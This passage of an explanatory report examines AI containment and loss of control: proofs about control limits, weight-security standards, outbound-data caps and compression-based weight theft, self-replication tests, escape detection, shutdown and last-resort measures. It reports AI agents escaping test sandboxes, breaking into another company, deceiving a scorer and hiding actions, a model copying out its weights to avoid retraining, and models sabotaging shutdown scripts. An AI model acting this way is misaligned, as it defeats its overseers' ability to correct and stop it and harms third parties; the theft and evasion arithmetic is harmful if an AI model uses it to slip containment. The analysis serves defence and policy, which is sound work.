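Using a better attacker in the tests doesn't remove the problem. Kang and Kim prove that an AI tester that gives up after a set number of attempts will find nothing in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are. Having a strong model attack a developer's own sandbox is well worth doing because it will find more flaws, but it won't show that none are left.

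All this is true, but it doesn't mean the defender must foresee every route. An air gap closes all ordinary network routes at once, including those nobody has thought of, and an invariant rules out whole classes of attack in the same way. Detection can also reverse the advantage, because a system that needs to stay unnoticed must get past every alarm, while its operators need only one to go off, provided they act on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

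Defenders can also design containment so that a single flaw is not enough to defeat it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recommends dividing authority among several people and requiring approvals through separate hardware, so that one conversation or one compromised operator cannot hand over control. The paper concedes that if every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and a superintelligence will find it, then control is futile and only alignment can help. Nobody has shown that this is true, and a very simple container may have no such flaw, which is a good reason to keep containers small.

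### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence by any means, including alignment. In *On Controllability of AI*, he focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He agrees that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs, and that developers could in theory design a safe system instead.

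But he thinks that they probably won't. At a leading machine-learning conference with some 10,000 people, he notes, a safety workshop might attract 100, or 1 per cent. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, the chance that one of them would build the first general AI would be

(10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 99) ≈ 9 per cent

which leaves a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with what is in effect an arbitrary system. This is a poor estimate, because attendance at a workshop says little about the few companies that build the most capable models, and a system built without much thought for safety is still not a random program. Yampolskiy's worry has a better basis in how developers make models. Even careful developers train them instead of writing them line by line, so they do not know in detail what program they have made.

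Two of his proofs concern perfect control, which containment does not require. In one, an operator gives an AI system the order "Disobey!", which it cannot obey or disobey without contradiction. Armies function even though a sergeant could give a soldier the same order. The paradox means that nobody can follow every possible order, but it doesn't prevent an operator from switching a machine off. In the other proof, a person who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would have to be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Even if that is true, an operator may be able to know the limits on a system's decisions without predicting each one, just as a chess player who cannot predict a program's next move can still be certain that it will be legal.

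His argument about time is harder to answer. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever tampers with it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, reconstructs his reasoning. Permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a catastrophe. A system that can modify itself could also store part of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the original program would not cover it.

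If the risk of a fatal failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent, however long people wait. Lasting safety therefore does not require perfection, as long as the risk falls fast enough. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, because AI systems will keep getting more capable. Computability theory cannot settle this, since it depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they have to hold.

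Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, and says they have offered only opinions. He fairly quotes people who disagree. Yudkowsky objects that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, adds that failing to solve a problem so far is weak evidence that it has no solution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the question as open, and asks whether any assurance of safety could be firm or only probabilistic. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. That policy does not really depend on his impossibility claim, because people might also refuse to build something if they lacked good evidence that they could control it.

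### When each argument begins to apply

The undecidability proof does not depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues require only that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and act on the world. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop connected to a robot arm meets that description, so the proof cannot explain why a superintelligence would be harder to contain than a laptop. The limit starts to matter in practice when something writes programs to fool the checker. Pérez-Acle's adversarial programs were only a few hundred characters long, well within the ability of current coding agents, and some of the agents in the July incident had already tried to deceive a scorer.

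The argument from unforeseen routes applies once a system can find flaws that its operators don't know about, as OpenAI's agents did. The argument gets stronger the more flaws remain and the faster the system finds them compared with the people repairing them. Nobody knows what level of capability, if any, would guarantee that a system could escape even a small, simple container.

Yampolskiy's argument about time depends on operators having no second chance. They did get one after the 2026 escapes, because they could still stop the agents and repair the flaws. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* warns that operators must have containment in place before a system starts improving itself faster than they can respond. But a failure could also become permanent if a system kept copies of itself running where its operators could not find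 them or shut them down, and that might be possible well short of superintelligence.

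## Keeping model weights in place and shutting down an escaped system

A developer can usually stop an escaped agent while its model still runs on the developer's own computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but OpenAI was running their models the whole time, so it could end the episode by stopping the models. If the agents had copied the weights to outside computers and started the model there, switching off all of OpenAI's hardware would not have affected the copy. Someone would have had to find the computers running it and persuade or force their owners to shut it down.

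A spy who stole the weights would also have a copy outside the developer's control. Many security measures therefore protect against both thieves and models that might try to copy themselves.

### Security levels for weights

The usual scale for this protection comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs; level 2, professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic attempt; level 3, criminal gangs and insiders; level 4, routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies; and level 5, those agencies' top-priority operations. Nevo has since called for a national programme to reach level 5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

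A top-priority operation might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

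The draft puts all work on the most capable models on an air-gapped network. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Researchers can work elsewhere on the network, and experiments that AI models carry out also run outside the enclaves. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The draft also sorts staff into five tiers of vetting and requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas.

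Such a network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues are considering a company whose models are close to automating AI research, and they expect internal deployment to be worth more to it than sales. That may prove true, but until then a company would have to keep its best model from customers or also run it somewhere less secure.

The task force's timetable implies that no leading developer had reached level 5 by early 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Some of what the draft requires is not yet on the market. For example, it requires an AI chip that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet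 staff well enough without government help. The July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure suggests that even ordinary internal security still needed improvement.

The draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI. It treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, and assumes the defences against foreign states will also work against it. This is reasonable for locked rooms, signed software and network limits. But vetting, a large part of the defence against human insiders, has no good equivalent for a model, because nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights.

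### Capping outbound data

Weights are much larger than anything a model normally has to send out, which gives the defender an advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The draft standard therefore calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The cap works even if nobody notices the attempted theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced a limit on outbound traffic as part of a wider set of security measures.

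The time needed to copy the weights out is

time = size in bits / bits per second

A 2-terabyte model has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second and about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

The cap must leave room for the model's legitimate output. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A 10-megabit line could serve 3.6 million such users. A service with 100 million users would need about 280 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled the whole line could take 2 terabytes in 16 hours. Half an hour of video contains tens of thousands of times as much data as the ten pages, so a video service would need a far higher cap. A cap therefore protects a research network or a small text service much better than a popular service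 that produces video.

Developers can tighten the cap on outgoing data by sending less, since text compresses well and they can remove the model's reasoning from each answer before it leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model give only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply for the user. This is the low-bandwidth oracle again, but the limit now protects the weights as well as the reader. The reply may lose some quality because the weaker model writes it.

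Training is harder to fit under a cap. Developers sometimes train one model across several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data throughout. Under the draft standard, any data too large for the cap would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training infeasible.

### Compression and other gaps

These times assume that a thief has to take the whole file. Developers compress models only as far as they can without making them slow or inaccurate, but Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with extra training. They estimate that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the 18.5 days to between about 4.5 and 28 hours.

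They also model a thief who can get only a little data out each day without being caught. Let M be the size of the model, k the number of times smaller the thief makes it, B the amount of data the thief can take in a day, and p the chance of detection on any day. Then

T = M / (k × B)

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

where T is the number of days the theft takes. With their figures for a text service, M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, B is at most 4.8 × 10⁹ bits and p is 0.1 per cent. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days and succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If the thief compresses the model 32 times, it takes 188 days and succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. The detection rate is a guess, though, and it matters a great deal. If it were 1 per cent a day, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time.

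The experiments give weaker support for the larger compression figures. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after retraining it lost only 1.6 points on a test of general knowledge. But a model with 7 billion weights, which they retrained much less, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight. They think very large models may compress better, by up to 160 times, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the compressed model still worked well. A cautious developer could set the cap 100 times lower anyway, but a 100-kilobit line would serve only 36,000 of the text users described above.

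An outbound cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, which is why so much of the draft standard deals with staff and buildings. Nor does it protect short secrets, such as a description of how a company trains its models, which might fit on a few pages and still help a rival build something similar. A cap is also useless for open-weight models, because their weights are already available to download.

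A model can also do serious harm without its weights leaving the company. An agent deployed internally might sabotage safety research, alter the monitoring software or start unauthorised copies of its model on the company's own machines.

### Whether models can copy themselves

To keep running on its own, an escaped system would have to find computing power, move the weights there, install the software that runs them and keep it all working. AISI tests these skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the groups. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. RepliBench tests each skill separately, so a model could pass many of the tasks and still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

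*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

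Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, have since tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave each agent a computer holding a set of weights and told it to break into a second machine, which ran a website with one security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain a login, copy the weights and software across, and start the model. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The table leaves out attempts where the model refused the task.

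| Model | Weights | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released more capable models since. However, while the open-weight models copied their own weights, the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs and copied Qwen's instead. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure how well those models can break into a machine and install a model. They don't show whether the models could steal their own weights from a guarded data centre.

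Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make more copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India without further human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when they ended the experiment.

The number of copies will grow only if each one produces more than one new copy, on average, before somebody stops it. If a copy gets to attack n suitable machines and succeeds with probability p each time, growth requires

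n × p > 1

In tests with Qwen3.5-122B, copies at the third step succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, so a copy would need 17 suitable targets to average at least one success. At a 33 per cent success rate, it would need four. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so time would not be much of an obstacle. Air and colleagues expect the main difficulty on the real internet to be finding enough vulnerable servers with the right hardware. The targets in the experiment had the powerful graphics processors that the model needs, had no defences beyond the flawed website, and stored a login where the agent could find it. The agents also knew which machine to attack.

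That difficulty will shrink as smaller models improve, because more computers will be able to run them. Outbound caps will also protect smaller models less well. For example, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B weights could be sent over a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about 26 hours.

None of these tests shows that a model would try to replicate without being asked. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts even as scores on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But models have tried when given a reason. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In another experiment, over half the models tested tried to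 replicate when the computer system they were managing came under strain. People could also deliberately release a system that copies itself, even if it had no motive of its own to do so.

Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies even as models have got better at it. The ability once triggered stricter safeguards under Anthropic's policy, but Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released. The companies may have judged that other abilities matter more, but given the test results, this is a strange time to stop treating replication as a warning sign.

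### Detecting an escape

Once a system escapes, its operators have to notice, work out what it is and where it came from, and decide who should act. They can then cut its access, shut it down and repair the damage. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that governments and developers had not agreed on which warning signs to look for. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can modify and run them in private.

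The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the events that would suggest an attack is coming and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven such indicators for AI. Five of them are scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The other two are pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. They combine these with a scale of warning levels:

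- Level 0: nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- Level 1: indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, with several indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5: controls have broken down, corrections do not work and the harm is large-scale.

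The July escape is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, tried to hide their actions and harmed a real company, which are features of level 4. The scale seems to be based on the assumption that the effects of a test stay inside it. It would be more useful if it also graded incidents by which systems an agent had reached. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". The July escape provided that evidence five months later.

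IST's Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. OpenAI took 11 days to recognise the escape, which supports the point about detection. That delay was not unusual in ordinary computer security, where Air and colleagues cite a typical detection time of 10 days for companies. In 10 days, a system that needed an hour per copy could make a great many copies.

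But some forms of containment work even when nobody has detected a problem. A hardware cap on outbound data slows an unnoticed theft, and an air gap blocks connections that nobody is monitoring. Verma's argument is much stronger once containment has failed, because every step in the response then depends on somebody knowing that the system has escaped.

### Finding the source and deciding who acts

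Victims of an attack by an escaped system may not know that an AI is responsible, and may suspect a foreign government. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response. A mistake could lead a government to retaliate against a country that was not involved.

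Hidden marks in the weights could help trace a stolen model. Brown and colleagues marked one layer of a model with the time and place that copy had been stored, and could still read the mark without error after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Investigators would also need the weights to read the mark, so they could not use it to identify an agent from the attack alone. To do that, someone would have to think to ask the right developer and compare its records with the victim's.

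Even a correct warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it, as OpenAI found in June. Somani and colleagues report that developers' safety policies lack a consistent approach to escalation and a clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend that developers set out who must be told and when, and practise the procedure regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. One sensible arrangement would let the staff on duty stop a run by themselves but require a senior person's approval to continue it. This would interrupt some expensive runs unnecessarily, but a false alarm does less harm than a break-in at another company.

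### Cutting access, shutting down and recovering

Operators can cut off a system's access before they fully understand it. They can cancel its passwords and keys, block its network connections and ask cloud companies to suspend the accounts it uses. Cutting off access was enough to end the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but it can deprive innocent users of service. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary tools such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may come too late if the system already controls substantial resources.

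How hard it is to shut down an escaped system depends on where it is running. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can turn them off. If it runs on rented machines, the cloud company has to act, and it may be in another country or have to respond in the middle of the night. If copies are running on private computers, somebody has to find and stop every one, because any copy left running might start spreading again.

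The switch should also be out of the system's reach. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a study that tested, in more than 100,000 trials, whether 13 leading models would interfere with being shut down. It reports that Grok 4 resisted in as many as 97 per cent of trials, and that some models sabotaged the script that was supposed to stop them. An agent that can sabotage a script on its own machine would find it harder to stop an operator from cutting power to the server that runs its model. Some proposed laws would require developers to have a shutdown capability, although a switch at the developer's offices would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

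To recover from an escape, the operators have to replace every password the system might have read, rebuild computers from clean copies and fix whatever let it out. Rebuilding alone may not be enough, as OpenAI found with its package server. Developers also need a complete list of the models they are running, so they do not miss related versions of the one that escaped.

### Last resorts

If copies had spread around the world, a government might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, assumes a system that threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. It examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

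The most extreme way to shut down an escaped system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, such a pulse could put about 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have particularly good shielding. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

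The pulses might do more harm to people than to the AI system. They could destroy power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight back, while the system recovered from backups or kept running on shielded machines. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a war and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the conditions for using this option could ever all be met.

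Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the internet has no off switch. One approach would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the routes that data takes would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. A government could also attack the physical network, but the network has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic would move to whatever remained.

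Any of these measures would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential infrastructure. They would also leave the existing copies running, and people would have to find them without the internet. A partial shutdown might slow the spread, because a damaged network might struggle to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights. It would do much less to stop the existing copies from coordinating, because the network could still carry short messages between them.

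The third option is to fight the system with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the system's copies. Both would have to break into computers and survive there, so they could disrupt innocent users' machines. A hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the escaped system had to steal computing power. But to win, the hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

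Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would do far less damage. Those measures are realistic only while there are few copies and somebody knows where they are.

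## How loss of control could threaten a state

RAND examined last resorts against an AI system that has already spread around the world and threatens a government's survival. To get that far, a system would have to act outside its limits, keep its access, obtain money or computing power, resist removal and then do harm on a national scale. Real incidents provide good evidence for the start of this sequence, but the rest is mostly inferred from experiments. A system could also harm a state without completing the sequence, for example if a government had already given it a role in national defence.

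### Acting outside limits and keeping access

To act outside its limits, a system needs both a way out and a reason to leave. In the 2026 escapes, the reason was usually an ordinary task that the agent was trying to finish, but a person could also supply one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how states should handle AI far more capable than people, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that one individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. They mention ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they expect a better system with instructions to "survive and spread" to be far more dangerous. Such a release starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once the person responsible can no longer stop the agent. Isolation can prevent accidents in a company's tests, but it does little to stop someone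 from downloading an open-weight model and deliberately setting it loose.

The system then has to keep its access after somebody notices it. Keeping access to other people's machines is a separate problem from keeping its own model running. When agents broke into Hugging Face, their model never left OpenAI's servers. In Palisade Research's tests, an open-weight model copied itself from machine to machine, but the researchers had instructed it to do so and had prepared the machines. Replacing passwords and blocking connections can stop the system at this point if somebody detects it before it has a copy elsewhere.

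### Money and computing power

An independent copy needs hardware, electricity and a network connection, which it must buy or steal. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* lists four characteristics of "self-sovereign" AI, crediting them to Song and her co-authors. Such a system decides for itself what to do, pays for its own computing power, moves its weights between providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools to changing conditions. The piece says today's leading systems may already be able to do all this. It also distinguishes self-sovereign systems from rogue ones, since an agent could in principle support itself by selling honest work without harming anyone.

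Suppose that a copy needs a machine that rents for $50 a day. If r is what each copy earns in a day and c is what it costs to run, the copies can support themselves only if

r ≥ c

and can pay for more copies only out of the surplus. At $50 each, 1,000 copies would have to bring in $50,000 a day. Honest work might not pay that much. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run the same model and sell the same work, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of the computing power. A copy of a leading developer's secret model would have more to sell, but its weights would be much harder to get out.

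Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an uncontrolled AI system might instead steal money by copying the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. But North Korea has trained staff and a territory where foreign police cannot arrest them, so its thefts do not show that an escaped agent could steal money and spend it. OpenAI's agents did take over a cloud sandbox in July 2026, which is some evidence that agents can obtain computing resources, but they did not move their model there.

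Cloud companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can interrupt this step by checking who their customers are and freezing suspicious accounts. Stolen machines require no payment, but a capable model needs powerful, expensive graphics processors, and their owners are fairly likely to notice someone else using them.

### Resisting removal

To survive a determined effort to remove it, a system would need spare copies, a way to tell when it was losing them, and the ability to replace them faster than people could find them. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and OpenAI's agents were back online within two days after the company rebuilt the package server. In both cases, people could still switch off the computers that ran the model.

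Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expect this to change, as they argue in their 2026 report *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. Hermes (2026) summarises the argument in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post by an AI system. Persistent and sovereign agents both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent still pursues a fixed goal, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To be minimally sovereign, an agent must keep its model hosted and be able to change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, make more copies of itself, coordinate them, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hayum and colleagues write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

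The summer's incidents support only part of this. Hermes classes them as persistent rather than sovereign, because the agents were pursuing narrow goals that somebody had set. The forecast therefore assumes that skills researchers have mostly seen separately will come together in one system, along with a lasting aim to survive. A person could put that aim in the system's instructions, so it need not arise by itself.

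The difference between persistent and sovereign agents may also matter less than it seems, because a persistent agent with an impossible task might be as hard to remove as a sovereign one. A fixed goal does not guarantee that an agent will stop, since the goal may be impossible. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were ones that no model had ever solved. An agent also has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, because it cannot finish a task once it is turned off.

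Hayum and colleagues want developers to build air-gapped environments for testing such agents and reliable ways to shut them down. They also propose a body of companies and public agencies modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009. The group mainly succeeded in blocking the internet addresses through which the worm's makers could have sent it orders. This tactic would achieve less against an AI system that makes its own decisions and needs no orders. A similar body would still be useful for tracing the machines that held copies of the AI system and contacting their owners.

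### How likely is the whole sequence?

Long chains of events usually seem less likely once somebody multiplies the probabilities. If p₁ is the chance that a system acts outside its limits and each later p is the chance of the next step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Averaging the success rate for each step over many systems and then multiplying the averages can understate the chance that a system completes every step. Suppose that half of all systems are weak and succeed at any step 10 per cent of the time, while the other half are strong and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages for five steps gives about 3 per cent. But the chance that a randomly chosen system completes all five is about 30 per cent, because nearly all the systems that do so are strong.

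These figures are invented, but the problem is real because the steps draw on the same skills. A system that is good at hacking is better at escaping containment, stealing passwords, taking over machines and returning after being removed. The overlap can also help defenders, since a well-secured network obstructs several steps at once.

### Automated AI research

People would have less time to interrupt the sequence if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Multiplied out, that is the work of a million researchers, though the overall gain would be much smaller because research also has to wait for experiments and hardware. But even a tenfold gain would fit a decade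 of progress into a year, and safeguards built for one generation of systems would have to contain a much more capable one a few months later.

Hendrycks and colleagues judge that if people ran this process at full speed with existing safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They point out that researchers cannot run the later stages repeatedly without risking losing control. This makes the claim hard to test, but it also means nobody could show in advance that the process was safe.

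Rivalry between states could push governments to take the risk anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic bomb test, a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk would be about 33,000 times higher. A developer could interrupt the process by having people approve each new generation of AI, but it would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

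### Attacks on infrastructure and government networks

A system outside its operators' control could attack the computers that run a country's electricity, water or government. The closest real event was a case of misuse. In November 2025, according to Just Security, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets worldwide and had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that outsiders do not know what the campaign achieved. The campaign is good evidence that AI can do most of the work of a hacking operation, but people started this one and did the rest, which an uncontrolled system would have to do itself. Claude's unintended actions on American government websites, disclosed in October 2026, show that an agent can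 end up on such sites by accident, though exploiting simple flaws in a public website is much easier than breaking into a classified network.

A state may lose control of an AI system that it built itself. Researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy write in Just Security that governments have powerful incentives to develop "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could run a long hacking campaign with little or no human direction. A government would have good reason to make such an agent self-sufficient, because investigators might trace any server its staff rented or any message they sent. It would also want the agent to be hard to detect and remove. If the agent then went wrong, these same qualities would make it hard to recall.

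Two programs much simpler than advanced AI have already spread further than people intended, though neither could generate a new method when an old one failed. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of all those on the internet. In 2017 NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, did enormous damage to companies in other countries.

Infrastructure is vulnerable partly because its operators are slow to fix known flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that some systems have to run without interruption, some depend on old software, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, so AI that finds flaws can help its developers at least as much as attackers. Such AI helps a water company much less if the company cannot install the fix. The harm may also outlast the attack, since replacing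 a large electrical transformer can take years and removing the AI system would not restore power.

Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that cybersecurity experts think familiar security controls and policy choices can largely manage the threat from hacking agents. This is probably right for organisations that use those controls. Keeping industrial machinery off the internet, for example, protects it whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The claim is more doubtful for organisations that have known for years what to do but have not done it, often because they lack staff or money.

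An uncontrolled system would also need a reason to attack infrastructure. A system that depends on data centres also needs electricity, so causing a blackout might shut it down. Serious damage therefore seems more likely to come as a side effect of an agent pursuing another goal, or from a weapon designed for sabotage.

### Failures inside defence and intelligence systems

An AI system used in a government's defence and intelligence agencies may start with access that an escaped agent would need months to obtain, and it does not have to copy itself, raise money or hide. CNAS (2026) warns that misalignment can arise in training without any adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. A misaligned model can look much like one that an enemy has tampered with, and many of the same tools help to detect both. But keeping spies away from the model does not prevent misalignment, and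 a security service used to looking for an enemy may miss a problem that arose in training.

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose a way to choose which permissions such a system should have. An agency first gives the model test questions based on its intended job. It then looks at the wrong answers, works out which permissions the model would need to act on them, and withdraws those that the right answer does not require. If W is the set of permissions that the wrong actions need and C is the set that the correct action needs, the candidates for removal are

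W − C

meaning everything in W that is not also in C. This is the principle of least privilege, with the model's own mistakes as a guide to what is dangerous.

One example is an AI assistant that handles classified records for an American intelligence agency. Somebody has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines are marked with a classification. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, suggest a classification for each and ask a trained person to check the suggestions. If it treats the unmarked lines as unclassified, or includes them in the summary without any marking, it could give the analyst top-secret information. Marking them all top secret without telling anyone could hide harmless information from people who need it.

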